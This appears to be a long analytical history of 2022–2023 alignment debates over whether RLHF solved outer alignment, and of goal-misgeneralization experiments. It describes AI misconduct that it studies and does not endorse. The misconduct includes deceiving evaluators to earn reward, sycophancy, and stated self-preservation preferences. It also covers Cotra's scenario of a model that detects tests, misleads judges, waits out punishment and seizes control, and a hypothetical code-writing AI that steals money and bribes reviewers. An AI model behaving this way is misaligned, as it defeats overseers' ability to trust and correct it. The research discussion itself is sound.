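Charbel-Raphaël thought that RLHF solved "80% of the problems of outer alignment" and would be part of the eventual solution, but had two reservations. RLHF does not solve problems beyond human supervision, where people don't know the right answer either. It also does not prevent a system from raising its score in ways that defeat the score's purpose, as the simulated robot hand did in 2017. Charbel-Raphaël found the hand a weak example, because OpenAI's animation clearly shows that it is not holding the ball.

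But readers of OpenAI's post know before watching that the grasp is fake. The evaluators had no such warning, so their mistake is less surprising.

The post gave no calculation behind the 80 percent, and the right figure depends on how one weighs the problems. If each task that customers gave InstructGPT counts equally, 80 percent may be too low. If the most important problems come from systems more capable than their evaluators, the figure could be close to zero, because those problems fall under the two reservations. The question's title therefore suggests the solution claim, but the text makes only a strong version of the adequacy claim.

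### The reward button

The most persistent critic in the thread denied that RLHF was any advance on outer alignment. The critic argued that it was just reinforcement learning with a person pressing the reward button, and that it didn't settle when the person should press it. People had trained animals this way long before computers existed. Early writers on the outer alignment problem, who called it by other names, had even used reinforcement learning as their standard example of what would go wrong.

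Richard Ngo asked for sources. He saw a large difference between saying that nobody can write down a reward function for human values and saying that nobody can specify rewards correctly by any method. Human feedback is a possible answer to the first problem, but if the early writers meant the second, they had already rejected human feedback as a solution.

The critic offered two passages by Yudkowsky. One responds to Bill Hibbard's proposal that an AI learn human values from people's smiles. In it, people train an AI to recognize happiness from camera images, labeling a smiling man and a smiling woman as positive examples and a cat, a frowning woman and a snowy mountain as negative ones. Even a million such examples might not teach the AI to exclude a microscopic smiling face, which it could then manufacture in enormous numbers.

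The other passage, from a comment about ten years old, was about the reward button. Pressing the button after moral actions might seem to make an AI moral as long as the AI could not outwit its trainers. A more capable AI would have a reason to encourage its trainers to believe this, and later to turn all available matter into reward circuitry.

Ngo accepted these sources. The critic was right that the idea of letting people supply the reward and the main objection to it were old. Both passages describe an AI that can do things its trainers never judged and could not stop, so they count against the claim that human feedback solved outer alignment. But they do not show that a learned reward would fail on summaries or customers' requests, and these writers had not shown whether people could supply enough judgments to train a large neural network. The critic granted that the engineering was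 an advance "in some sense" but thought it changed nothing fundamental and had done substantial harm.

The example of smiling faces came up in another forum exchange, where one participant thought it too narrow. The participant said developers would train an advanced AI on people's judgments of its behavior across a wide range of tasks, and that it was much less clear why such broad training should generalize badly. An opponent replied that a contractor's judgment after a minute's thought reveals no more about human preferences than a smile does, and argued that smiles carry more information because they vary more than approval ratings.

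The argument about information is weak because a signal can vary a lot without measuring the right thing. A comparison of two summaries does at least show which one a person prefers, while a smile shows that someone is pleased but not what pleased them. Broad training also makes some mistakes less likely, such as confusing happiness with the shape of a mouth. But it cannot cover behavior that people are unable to judge, including the deception that worried the opponent.

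### How much optimization a reward can withstand

Ngo argued that a method could count as progress without resting on a new principle. He judged methods by how far a system can optimize a reward before it does something unintended. Systems can optimize rewards learned from people further than earlier rewards before this happens, and he expected better human feedback and debate to raise that limit. The main question was whether the limit would come anywhere near what developers would need to automate most alignment research.

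The critic objected to the word "earlier", since human rewards were as old as any others. Ngo said he meant the rewards that researchers had actually used, such as scores in Go and StarCraft. In more complex settings, they had rewarded curiosity, which means seeking out the unfamiliar, or empowerment, which means keeping many options open. He doubted that any of these rewards could withstand much optimization, except in settings so simple that it is hard for anything bad to happen.

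A reward that withstands more optimization is better for outer alignment, no matter who first thought of human rewards or when. Stiennon and colleagues' comparison of the learned reward with ROUGE supports Ngo on this point.

But in the same experiments, the learned reward also failed past a certain amount of optimization. Suppose a hand-written reward becomes misleading after 10 units of optimization and a learned one after 40. The learned reward is better, but it still fails on a task that requires 400. Ngo's argument supports the claim that rewards had improved, but he left open whether they had improved enough.

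Charbel-Raphaël tried to make the progress concrete by saying that RLHF had solved "the 'backflip' alignment problem". The critic replied that by this standard every new capability solves an alignment problem. A larger model would solve the problem of pretending to be Barack Obama, and a robot body would solve the problem of folding towels.

The comparison with towels misrepresents the 2017 experiment. A model without arms cannot fold towels whatever its reward, but OpenAI's simulated robot could do backflips with either a hand-written or a learned reward, and did better ones with the learned reward. Charbel-Raphaël had overstated the case too, by writing that an agent trained on a hand-written reward would crash.

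Two commenters in other threads took opposing views in shorter comments. One recalled that putting human values into a reward function had looked impossible a decade earlier, and counted it as progress that people now expected companies to use something like RLHF by default. The other said RLHF made no progress on outer alignment because it directly rewards deceiving people. On this view, any case for RLHF had to rest on making AI systems more useful as supervisors or researchers that could then help with the rest of the problem.

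### Looking good and being safe

Another participant in the original thread wrote that policies that look good to an evaluator in training are not necessarily safe to pursue without limit, so RLHF was not outer aligned at all under the division into outer and inner alignment. This standard is close to Hubinger's definition of outer alignment.

Charbel-Raphaël agreed that RLHF breaks under arbitrary optimization, and said that developers use a KL penalty for this reason, though it is hard to set. He thereby largely conceded the point, because the penalty discourages a system from seeking out the highest-scoring outputs but does not make those outputs any better. A very strong penalty would keep even a perfect optimizer close to its starting model. The system might then be safe if the starting model was, but it could do little that the starting model could not.

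The same participant objected that the reward model only approximates people's judgments and that even ordinary training can exploit its errors, so the trained system may differ greatly from one that people had judged directly at every step. Charbel-Raphaël called this wrong because people preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on demonstrations. But Ouyang and colleagues showed only that training on a learned reward with a penalty did better than imitation. They did not train a model on fresh human judgments of every output, so their result doesn't show how much worse the approximation made the model.

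A further objection, which went unanswered, was that people can reward only what a system already does, so what they can specify depends on the behavior they can get out of it. The Enduro agent of 2017 is a partial counterexample, since it rarely passed cars until people taught it to by rewarding progress toward passing. Rewarding progress works less well for shaping how a system thinks, because an evaluator who sees only the output cannot tell which reasoning produced it. The participant who raised these problems did not consider RLHF beyond saving, but thought it fell far short of what was needed.

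### Ten minutes for each comparison

The critic had said that RLHF in practice meant hiring workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and having them think about each item "for like a few seconds". Jacob Hilton, one of the InstructGPT researchers, replied that this was mostly wrong. He agreed that whether RLHF produces an outer aligned objective depends entirely on what people reward, but said most of the difficulty lay in getting them to reward the right thing, and to do so often enough to train a model.

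Hilton's example was WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web and citing what it found. The contractors who judged its answers generally had a university degree. They had a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial that the researchers checked by hand, and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. The model's citations helped them check its statements. Hilton estimated that about a third of the work on WebGPT went into getting better judgments than hastily hired workers would give after a few seconds of thought, or about two-thirds if the work on citations is included.

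The critic conceded that "seconds" was wrong and apologized, but still saw no big difference between these contractors and Mechanical Turk workers. The revised description was of people with about half an hour of training who thought about each item for a few minutes.

Hilton was right about the facts, and the summarization work supports the larger point, because the models stopped just copying text from their sources once OpenAI worked more closely with its labelers.

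A contractor given ten minutes and a list of citations can catch an invented fact, but better working conditions cannot correct errors that the best available evaluators would also make. Hilton placed most hope in using AI to assist evaluators. The critic thought this was reasonable to work on but expected most such methods to fail on much more capable systems, though neither of them had evidence about such systems.

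Hilton wrote that solving inner alignment would probably depend on good outer alignment, and that it was very uncertain how much of the risk came directly from outer failures. Hilton did not say that outer alignment was the easier problem.

### A success story and a flat denial

Four days after Charbel-Raphaël's question, the LessWrong user Noosphere89 posted "A first success story for Outer Alignment: InstructGPT", arguing that InstructGPT was more aligned than GPT-3 because it was more truthful and made up facts less often. Noosphere89 also wrote that RLHF did basically nothing about inner alignment, that the results were early and partial, and that it was unclear whether the success would carry over to more capable models, since InstructGPT was less intelligent than a person.

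The results on made-up facts support this qualified claim of adequacy well, but the results on truthfulness support it less, since OpenAI's researchers called that improvement small. Noosphere89 also wrote that OpenAI had tried to get the model to internalize human preferences and had partly succeeded. The evidence does not establish this, because people had compared the model's answers, and a model can give better answers without having internalized the preferences of the people who judge them.

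On December 12 Charlie Steiner, who was posting one short opinion on alignment a day, argued the opposite, that RLHF, amplification and debate do not solve outer alignment. Steiner had heard people claim "surprisingly often" that one of them did. Some had just learned of the problem and saw no obstacle. Others thought that human values could not be so hard to identify, especially if people only had to check the work of AI tools. Steiner named none of these people, so the post is evidence that the claim was circulating but not of who made it.

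Steiner's main argument was that all three methods reward what people find convincing, whether or not it is true. This would do little harm if people's mistakes were rare and random, but people make systematic mistakes and find some lies more attractive than the truth, as politics shows. The methods are therefore not a solution, because they would work only if people became rational.

The robot hand and the copied summaries support this argument as it applies to plain human feedback. The argument is less secure for debate. Steiner thought debate would amount to manipulating the judge, and Irving hoped honesty would win, but by 2022 neither view had much evidence.

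### "Alive and in charge"

In the comments on Steiner's post, a user called JanB came closer than Charbel-Raphaël had to claiming that RLHF solved outer alignment. JanB asked how an AI trained with RLHF could kill everyone if developers had already solved inner alignment and wireheading, in which a system takes control of the channel that delivers its reward. JanB argued that any halfway reasonable supervision would discourage killing people, and that society could fix lesser failures in the usual way, through repeated attempts, new ideas and regulation. On this view, a reward that left people "alive and in charge" would solve the important part of outer alignment, and RLHF seemed to provide such a reward.

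One reply was that such supervision would only discourage getting caught. Steiner pointed out that in small experiments a system cannot take over the process that judges it, so the worst it can do is deceive its evaluators. In the real world, a reward model might learn, correctly, that actions affecting the rating process lead to special ratings. The AI would then have a reason to seize that process.

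Steiner agreed that if developers could prevent this, the AI probably would not kill everyone, although powerful plans that had fooled evaluators in training might still kill people by accident. But Steiner wanted an AI with an incentive to do the best things, and so considered it an outer alignment failure even if the AI only failed to do what people wanted.

JanB and Steiner disagreed partly about definitions. JanB would accept any reward that people could survive and correct, while Steiner wanted one that was good to maximize. JanB's condition about wireheading also removes much of the difficulty, since a system might try to take over the reward channel because it had become more capable than its evaluators. JanB regarded wireheading as separate from outer alignment because it can happen with any reward. By Hubinger's test, though, an objective is bad if a system gets the most reward by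 seizing control of its evaluators, even if other objectives have the same fault.

On December 14, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research distinguished two ways RLHF could fail. People may not know whether an action is good, or may be wrong about it, in which case their feedback selects for deception. Even if their feedback is perfect, a system could behave well until it has a chance to seize power. Shlegeris expected RLHF to be part of good alignment plans but considered it too general a technique to be a plan itself. He was more enthusiastic about methods that use RLHF as a component than about improving RLHF alone.

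JanB questioned whether these two kinds of failure made the same case against RLHF. Scalable oversight is meant to deal with mistaken evaluators, but a system that behaves well only until it has a chance to misbehave threatens any method that relies solely on judging outputs. JanB added that people rarely explained why evaluators' mistakes would lead to catastrophe, and suggested that making RLHF more efficient might reduce those mistakes, because developers could use fewer judgments, made by experts with plenty of time. This is reasonable for tasks that experts can judge, but it does not help where experts also cannot tell good work from bad.

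### The asker's second thoughts

Charbel-Raphaël returned to the subject on January 29, 2023, in *Compendium of problems with RLHF*. The first problem listed was that RLHF is confusing. Charbel-Raphaël (2023) wrote that human judgment is so fragile that "even junior alignment researchers like me" had taken RLHF for a "not-too-bad-solution" to outer alignment. Charbel-Raphaël called a later survey by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the "polished version" of the compendium. The survey lists Charbel-Raphaël Segerie as an author.

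The compendium restated the case for progress, repeating the backflip example and Ngo's argument about optimization. It added that politeness is also complex, yet ChatGPT had roughly learned it. It then listed 20 problems, several of them from the replies to the November question. One was that RLHF is a process for collecting judgments and does not specify what people should want. Researchers at Anthropic had also recently found that larger models trained with RLHF tended to agree insincerely with users and expressed a preference for preserving themselves.

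Christiano gave another example, a language model that OpenAI had trained to write text with positive sentiment. The model came to treat wedding parties as the most positive subject and steered whatever it was writing toward one. Charbel-Raphaël took this as weak evidence that the model would maximize its reward by any means necessary. Turner objected that the story didn't show this. Training can strengthen a habit of writing about weddings without giving the model the goal of getting reward. The story is better evidence that the reward was bad, since nobody at OpenAI wanted a wedding in every text.

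The compendium presented getting an AI to accept being shut down as less of a concern. Charbel-Raphaël argued that people can easily judge whether a system has obeyed a shutdown request, and that it would be easy to train a robot with ChatGPT's level of ability to obey one. Steiner replied that ChatGPT only produces text and has no skill at acting in the physical world, and that a robot with comparable skill there would face problems ChatGPT never had. Charbel-Raphaël accepted part of this but still expected simple training on shutdown requests to work. They disagreed about whether good behavior in a chatbot shows much about more capable systems of other kinds.

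Charbel-Raphaël concluded that plain RLHF solved none of the problems on Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. The compendium also reported the researcher Davidad's distinction between using RLHF alone as a plan and using it as one part of a broader plan. This explains some of the disagreement in November, because people who rejected RLHF as a complete solution and people who expected it to be part of one could both be right.

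One reader complained that the list omitted each problem's likelihood, severity and supporting evidence. The criticism is fair, because insincere agreement had appeared in tests, while other items were predictions about systems that did not yet exist. A list of 20 problems does not by itself refute the 80 percent estimate. But by January Charbel-Raphaël was attributing the earlier view to confusion.

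### Christiano looks back

Christiano had published a retrospective four days earlier, on January 25. He still defended his work on human feedback, but not as a solution to outer alignment. Since 2015 he had thought that the most straightforward way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by the results they expected, and to train it to favor the actions they rated highly.

He had also expected the plain version of this to run into problems, and perhaps to fail completely. Results are often hard to judge, and a system that turned against its overseers might do so too fast for them to respond. He did not know whether such problems would become fatal before AI had transformed society.

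Before the 2017 experiment, many researchers had not yet considered these difficulties. They assumed that human judgments would cost too much. Christiano wanted to show otherwise so that people would start working on the harder problems and on remedies such as amplification. He had considered using a program as the judge, but Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that real people would make the result more persuasive.

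By Christiano's account, the main purpose of the 2017 work was to show that the method was feasible. He was writing more than five years later, but his account fits the 2017 paper's conclusion and his own 2018 post on the method's dangers.

Christiano also warned readers not to assume that an improvement in RLHF is an improvement in alignment. He said researchers should be able to name the important failure their project would help with. But he thought RLHF had fixed basic faults in language models and made deeper ones easier to work on. Some critics worried that it hid faults without fixing them. Christiano answered that without RLHF, developers would have patched the same faults with cruder methods, and that researchers could still study models trained without it.

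In the comments, one reader attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano disagreed, because he saw only a modest difference between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to imitate good answers, and text-davinci-003, which it had trained with reinforcement learning. He thought that ChatGPT succeeded more because it was conversational and easy for the public to use, and that training it to imitate good dialogues would have worked about as well. If he was right, ChatGPT's popularity is poor evidence that learned rewards are adequate.

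People outside these threads also worried about the gap between current and future systems. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that the world had only about 300 alignment researchers, and criticized some of them for working on techniques that might succeed now but would predictably fail on superhuman systems.

### Who made which claim

| Who | When | Position | Which of the four claims |
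|---|---|---|---|
| Charbel-Raphaël | November 4, 2022 | RLHF solves 80 percent of outer alignment, but not what people cannot supervise | Adequacy, in a strong form |
| The main critic | Replies to that question | Human rewards are an old idea and no advance on outer alignment | None |
| Ngo | Replies to that question | Learned rewards withstand more optimization than earlier ones | Adequacy, as a matter of degree |
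| Hilton | Replies to that question | Most of the work is in getting people to reward the right thing | Feasibility, given enough care |
| Noosphere89 | November 8, 2022 | InstructGPT is a first, partial success | Adequacy, in part |
| Steiner | December 12, 2022 | RLHF rewards convincing falsehoods | Rejects the solution claim |
| JanB | Comments on Steiner's post | RLHF seems to solve the important part, wireheading aside | Solution, in a narrowed form |
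| Shlegeris | December 14, 2022 | RLHF is a likely component of a plan, not a plan | Rejects the solution claim for RLHF alone |
| Christiano | January 25, 2023 | RLHF was a useful first step with known difficulties | Feasibility, and adequacy for basic faults |
| Charbel-Raphaël | January 29, 2023 | RLHF is progress but insufficient | Adequacy, in part; rejects the solution claim |

None of these nine people claimed without qualification that human feedback solved outer alignment, and neither did Leike in his essay that December. Only JanB made a narrower version of the claim. Steiner's remark suggests that there were others, but it gives no names or numbers. Nobody in the table argued, as Hubinger had in 2020, that outer alignment was easier than inner alignment.

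## Did these results move attention toward inner failures?

Human feedback could have changed what alignment researchers worked on even if few of them thought it had solved outer alignment. On one account, the experiments of 2017 to 2022 made choosing a reward look manageable, so researchers turned to the wrong goals that systems can learn even from a good reward. The dates roughly fit this account, since the first experiments on goal misgeneralization came out in 2021 and a second set followed in 2022.

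If this account is right, we would expect the researchers who ran those experiments to have cited progress on rewards as a reason to study other problems. They gave several reasons for their work, but they did not give this one.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and rewarded it only for getting the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

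The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin at random 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time. The more often they did this, the less often the agents ran past the coin in the test. Even 2 percent cut these failures to roughly a third, although the agents died or got stuck more often. A little variety was enough to correct the goal, but the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

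They also trained agents in mazes. One agent always found a piece of cheese in the upper right corner during training, and it kept going to that corner after the cheese moved. Another learned to collect a yellow gem and then went for a yellow star. Leike discussed this second result in 2022.

In a game of keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still sought out keys it didn't need. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

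Saying that these agents had goals is an interpretation of their behavior. In a 2022 version of the paper, Koch and colleagues made the idea more exact by calculating whether a path across a grid was better explained by an agent heading for some square or by a device that reacts to whatever is in front of it according to a fixed rule. They tested this on paths they had generated themselves. A path to the goal's former location had a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7 percent for a path that started somewhere new and wandered at random. The method can tell a wrong goal from confusion, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

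Koch and colleagues also examined the two parts of the CoinRun agent, an actor that picks moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was about the same whether or not a coin was visible, but it was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. They then replaced the wall at the end with one the agent could pass through. The actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. They pointed out that such a mismatch could make an agent pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

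Scores alone can hide this kind of failure. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, since agents can run into the coin by accident. Without the baseline, the standard agent's score might suggest that it had partly learned the right goal, but the small difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

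### Correct feedback and wrong goals at DeepMind

*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to systems trained without reinforcement learning. Under its definition, the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, so a system that simply breaks does not count.

The researchers' main example was an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers paired it with a partner that always went the wrong way, it kept following and collecting penalties, and it did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could see its past rewards, so it had enough information to notice the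 mistake. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which lowered its score much less.

Other researchers had built that agent for a different purpose. Shah and colleagues designed three further examples themselves:

- *Shields.* An agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it went on collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents that trained on games of 100 steps did not.
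- *Trees.* An agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. Once it had become good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.
- *Sums.* The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of working out an expression with two unknown numbers by asking the user for each. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?"

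Shah and colleagues suggested that InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store might be a fifth example of goal misgeneralization. If the model had trained mostly on harmless questions, it could have learned to give informative answers to any question. But labelers had put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the fault was in the reward. One of the InstructGPT researchers guessed that labelers had disagreed about such answers, which left the cause unclear.

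Shah and colleagues also described a hypothetical catastrophe involving human feedback. A company trains an AI system to write software, using a reward model trained on programmers' comparisons. The system learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button that accepts its code. For a long time, the best way to do this is to write useful code. Later the system hacks into financial systems, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues thought the story implausible in its details but knew of no technical reason to rule out such a catastrophe.

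They also acknowledged that examples designed to show a failure reveal little about how common it is. The experiments showed that a correct reward does not guarantee a correct goal, but not whether wrong goals or wrong rewards would cause more trouble in practice.

### The reasons researchers gave

Koch and colleagues wrote that failures of this kind "have the potential to be particularly dangerous". A capable system with the wrong objective can do much more harm than an incompetent one that causes an accident, such as a self-driving car that fails to brake, and it gets more dangerous as it improves. Ngo and colleagues later made a similar point about systems that plan ahead. Better predictions normally reduce mistakes, but they also help a system pursue the wrong goal if its internal measure of success is biased.

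The main inspiration for the CoinRun experiments was a 2019 paper on learned optimization by Hubinger and colleagues. The 2022 version of the CoinRun paper cites none of the three human feedback experiments. It does cite Ibarz's 2018 work on Atari, but agents in that work exploited a frozen reward model, which hardly suggests that the problem of choosing rewards was under control. Koch and colleagues called reward specification a distinct problem and did not say how close it was to being solved.

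Shah and colleagues came somewhat closer to supporting the claim that these results moved attention toward inner failures. "Much work considers the case where the designers provide an incorrect specification," they wrote, before introducing goal misgeneralization as another way for a system to end up with the wrong goal. Hubinger had similarly complained in 2020 that work on the main proposals had neglected inner alignment. But the amount of work on a problem is a poor guide to how close it is to being solved, since researchers may work on it because it is hard. Shah and colleagues also advised developers to "first ensure that we train with a good scoring function" before trying to prevent goal misgeneralization. They would have had little reason to say this if they thought human feedback had already provided one.

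*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about the CoinRun experiments, suggests another motive. jbkjr and Langosco hoped the examples would convince machine learning researchers outside the alignment community that goal misgeneralization was a real problem. They compared the examples to CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an OpenAI agent went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. CoastRunners had made reward misspecification easy to see, but there was no equivalent example for goal misgeneralization. One reader praised the videos because they clearly showed an agent "doing dumb stuff". The lack of convincing demonstrations was enough reason to run the experiments, regardless of what anyone thought of human feedback.

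The ideas behind the experiments were also older than most of the human feedback results. Matthew Barnett proposed the game of keys and chests in 2019, and Hubinger suggested the cheese maze. Koch and colleagues traced public discussion of related worries to 2016, a year before OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human comparisons. The 2020 summarization results and InstructGPT therefore cannot have started this line of research, though they might have drawn more people to it.

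Deceptive alignment was another reason to study learned goals. Shah and colleagues pointed out that a deceptive system would behave exactly like the intended one in training, so even a perfect reward would give both the same score. A researcher who took this possibility seriously could consider it more urgent than reward misspecification and still think both problems were unsolved.

Assuming a correct reward lets researchers isolate one kind of failure. If CoinRun had also given points for touching the wall at the end of the level, nobody could have told whether the agent ran there because of a bad reward or because it had learned the wrong goal. The researchers avoided this problem by choosing a game with a simple reward they could trust. This experimental design doesn't imply any view about how hard it would be to specify human values.

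The best evidence that optimism about outer alignment moved attention toward inner failures is Hubinger's remark in 2020 that outer alignment had seen significant progress. Hubinger also advised the CoinRun team, so this view may have influenced the first experiments. But Hubinger based it on amplification and debate, not on the results with robots, games or summaries. At most, this evidence suggests that optimism about outer alignment in general encouraged work on inner alignment.

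### Few measures of attention

There is little evidence about how the whole field divided its attention. Surveys of researchers or course reading lists from before and after each human feedback experiment might reveal a shift. The available evidence is mainly a call for research and a literature review, both of which came after the CoinRun experiments. They show what some researchers cared about then, but not whether their priorities had changed or why.

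*Measuring and forecasting risks*, the call for research, asked for work on both problems. One question was how good human supervision has to be for reward learning to work, with quality measured, for instance, by how much time or money supervisors receive. Another was whether reward models would misgeneralize and cause "coherent but misdirected behavior" in new situations. The call cited the CoinRun experiments, which were about learned goals, as a reason to study learned rewards more closely.

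In a post of November 1, 2022, eight DeepMind researchers, among them Shah and Varma, sorted well-known accounts of existential risk from AI by technical cause. Vika (2022), *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, includes the post in a collection of the team's writing on how AI might cause a catastrophe. Bad feedback and goal misgeneralization both played a substantial part in five of the accounts, by Joseph Carlsmith, Christiano, Cotra, Ngo and Shah. The team's own favored account also combined the two, and Cotra's came closest to it.

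A month after publishing their paper on goal misgeneralization, Shah and Varma still gave bad feedback a large role. The count needs some caution, because the team classified an account as involving bad feedback if even one of a huge number of training examples received it, though they admitted that one example would probably make no difference. They also noted that the five accounts would still hold if either cause were missing.

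In the comments, a critic started from the same two causes but doubted that the most likely failure was a system deliberately deceiving people to gain power. The critic thought human feedback already selected for actions that deceive people, so catastrophe did not require a deliberate plan. If companies let systems trained this way run most of the economy because it was profitable, people might lose control without any system intending it. One of the review's authors disagreed, guessing that catastrophe from misaligned AI was about 20 times as likely to involve deliberate deception as not. This author also had a practical reason to concentrate on deliberate deception, which was that if an AI system knows it is doing something its designers did not want, researchers may be able to find that knowledge inside it without first specifying all of human values.

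Ngo and colleagues also considered both problems. The forum version of their account divides AI development into three phases. The main problem is reward misspecification in the first phase, reward misspecification and deceptive alignment in the second, and goal misgeneralization in the third. This order reflects when each problem becomes prominent, not how hard it is to solve.

Researchers also used some of the same remedies for both problems. Shah and colleagues included debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling among their ideas for preventing goal misgeneralization. They hoped a second AI system would have the same knowledge as the first and could reveal when the first was behaving badly. A project on debate could therefore count as work on either problem, which makes any tally of research by topic hard to interpret.

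### Cotra's takeover scenario

In July 2022, six months after OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model, Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that ordinary training on human feedback could lead AI systems to seize power. This is the strongest evidence from that year against the idea that researchers had stopped worrying about the reward. Cotra imagined a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people at a computer, then learns by reinforcement from human judgments and other scores on a wide range of tasks.

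The argument assumes that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce models that transform science, and that the companies take only basic safety measures. Cotra adopted the first and third assumptions to see what would follow, without claiming they were true. Given all three, she thought an AI takeover was more likely than not.

1. Alex comes to understand its training. It learns from human feedback, reads about machine learning and helps to do research in that field. It knows that people are judging it and what mistakes they tend to make.
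2. It learns to play what Cotra called "the training game". Sometimes people reward a false answer because they believe it. Cotra's example was a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would earn more by hiding the discovery that the Earth goes around the Sun. A model that is honest except when dishonesty pays therefore gets more reward than one that is always honest.
3. Magma corrects the faults it notices. It hires more careful judges and penalizes bad behavior, and Alex becomes safe in every situation that Magma can test. But this only changes which behavior earns the most reward. Alex still does best by misleading the new judges where it can.
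4. Magma puts huge numbers of copies to work. They speed up research so much that people no longer understand most of what they do and judge them by crude signs, such as whether profits are rising.
5. The copies take control. Once they are powerful enough, they can get more reward by seizing the computers that record it than by continuing to please people.

The second step is a failure of outer alignment, because the reward favors deception and the model learns what the reward favors. In Cotra's view, even the takeover at the end is not a "failure" of generalization, since Alex would be applying its skill at earning reward to a new situation. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, lost reward when the coin moved. Other researchers classify failures differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, for example, discusses reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Whether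 Cotra's scenario counts as attention to inner or outer failures therefore depends partly on the definitions.

Cotra also considered that Alex might not care about reward. Training might instead give it a mixture of other drives, much as evolution gave people desires for money and companionship. She thought such a system would probably still seek control, since people could otherwise keep changing it or switch it off. If Magma punished it for a failed early attempt, Alex might just learn to wait for a better chance.

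Some people Cotra had spoken to thought training might naturally favor honesty because it is simpler than deception. She found this unconvincing because training would have to be good enough to produce a brilliant scientist, yet still settle on honesty when dishonesty reliably earned more reward. In adversarial training, developers construct situations that might tempt a system to misbehave and penalize it if it does. Cotra argued that this would encourage Alex, her hypothetical AI system, to work out when it was probably being tested. Her argument was about systems that did not exist in 2022, and no experiment at the time had tested its main steps.

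A footnote in the essay gives the causal story some support. Cotra wrote that many researchers saw fully automated rewards as dangerous while being "mostly optimistic about human feedback". Good results may well have contributed to that optimism, but she did not say so, nor did she say that the optimism led these researchers to study inner alignment. She complained that many people in AI thought a takeover was unlikely and expected ordinary safety work to prevent it. Reassurance about the reward may instead have led people to worry less about AI risk altogether.

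Around this time, some attention moved from plain human feedback to improving human judgments. In a discussion of Cotra's essay, one participant said that many safety researchers had worked on human feedback even though they expected that, on its own, it would probably lead to takeover. They wanted a foundation for debate and similar methods, and a baseline to compare those methods with. The participant thought safety researchers should now spend little additional time refining the basic method, and considered OpenAI's work on models that criticize answers a better direction. That work still aims to improve the training signal, so it belongs with outer alignment.

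### Turner's objection to the division

Alex Turner thought that dividing alignment into outer and inner problems had itself misled researchers. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* criticizes the plan of perfecting an objective and then getting an AI to care only about that objective. Turner thought both steps were extremely hard and unnecessary.

Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. To solve the outer problem, they might grade each of its plans by how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect the plan to produce. To solve the inner problem, they would make the AI care about getting high grades. But then it would not care about diamonds, so if it could find a plan that fooled the grader into expecting a trillion diamonds, it would choose that plan over one that produced a thousand real ones. Turner was 95 percent confident that any such objective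 would have inputs that earned high grades for reasons unrelated to what its designers wanted.

Turner argued that a reward doesn't have to describe the goal developers want a system to have, just as a sculptor's chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. When developers reward an AI for putting away trash, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. With the right sequence of rewards, the AI might come to care about tidiness, even if a perfect optimizer of those rewards would do something terrible. Ngo had made a related point in 2020, writing that researchers should worry less about the extreme optima of objective functions and more about how training examples shape a system's motivations.

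On this view, Hubinger's test for outer alignment sets the wrong standard. A reward model that scores strange outputs too highly could still be useful if the system being trained never searches for them. Developers would then not need the reward to stay good under perfect optimization, so good results from human feedback would matter more than they do under Hubinger's definition.

Cotra thought it natural to expect a capable system trained on reward to keep maximizing reward after training, while Turner thought such systems probably would not make reward their main goal. Even if Turner is right, errors in human feedback could still do harm. If people sometimes reward Alex for deceiving them, training strengthens whatever produced the deception. Developers would still need to know which rewards lead to which motives. Turner's main evidence that good values can develop without a perfect objective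 was that human values had done so, which is encouraging but does little to show how to repeat it in a neural network.

Turner did want researchers to pay more attention to what training builds inside a system, but the reason was nearly the opposite of the one in the causal story. Researchers had failed to find a safe objective even for tasks as simple as duplicating a strawberry and then doing nothing else, and Turner took those failures as a sign that they should stop looking for safe objectives.

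## From 2023: does a model's grasp of human values show that specification was the easier problem?

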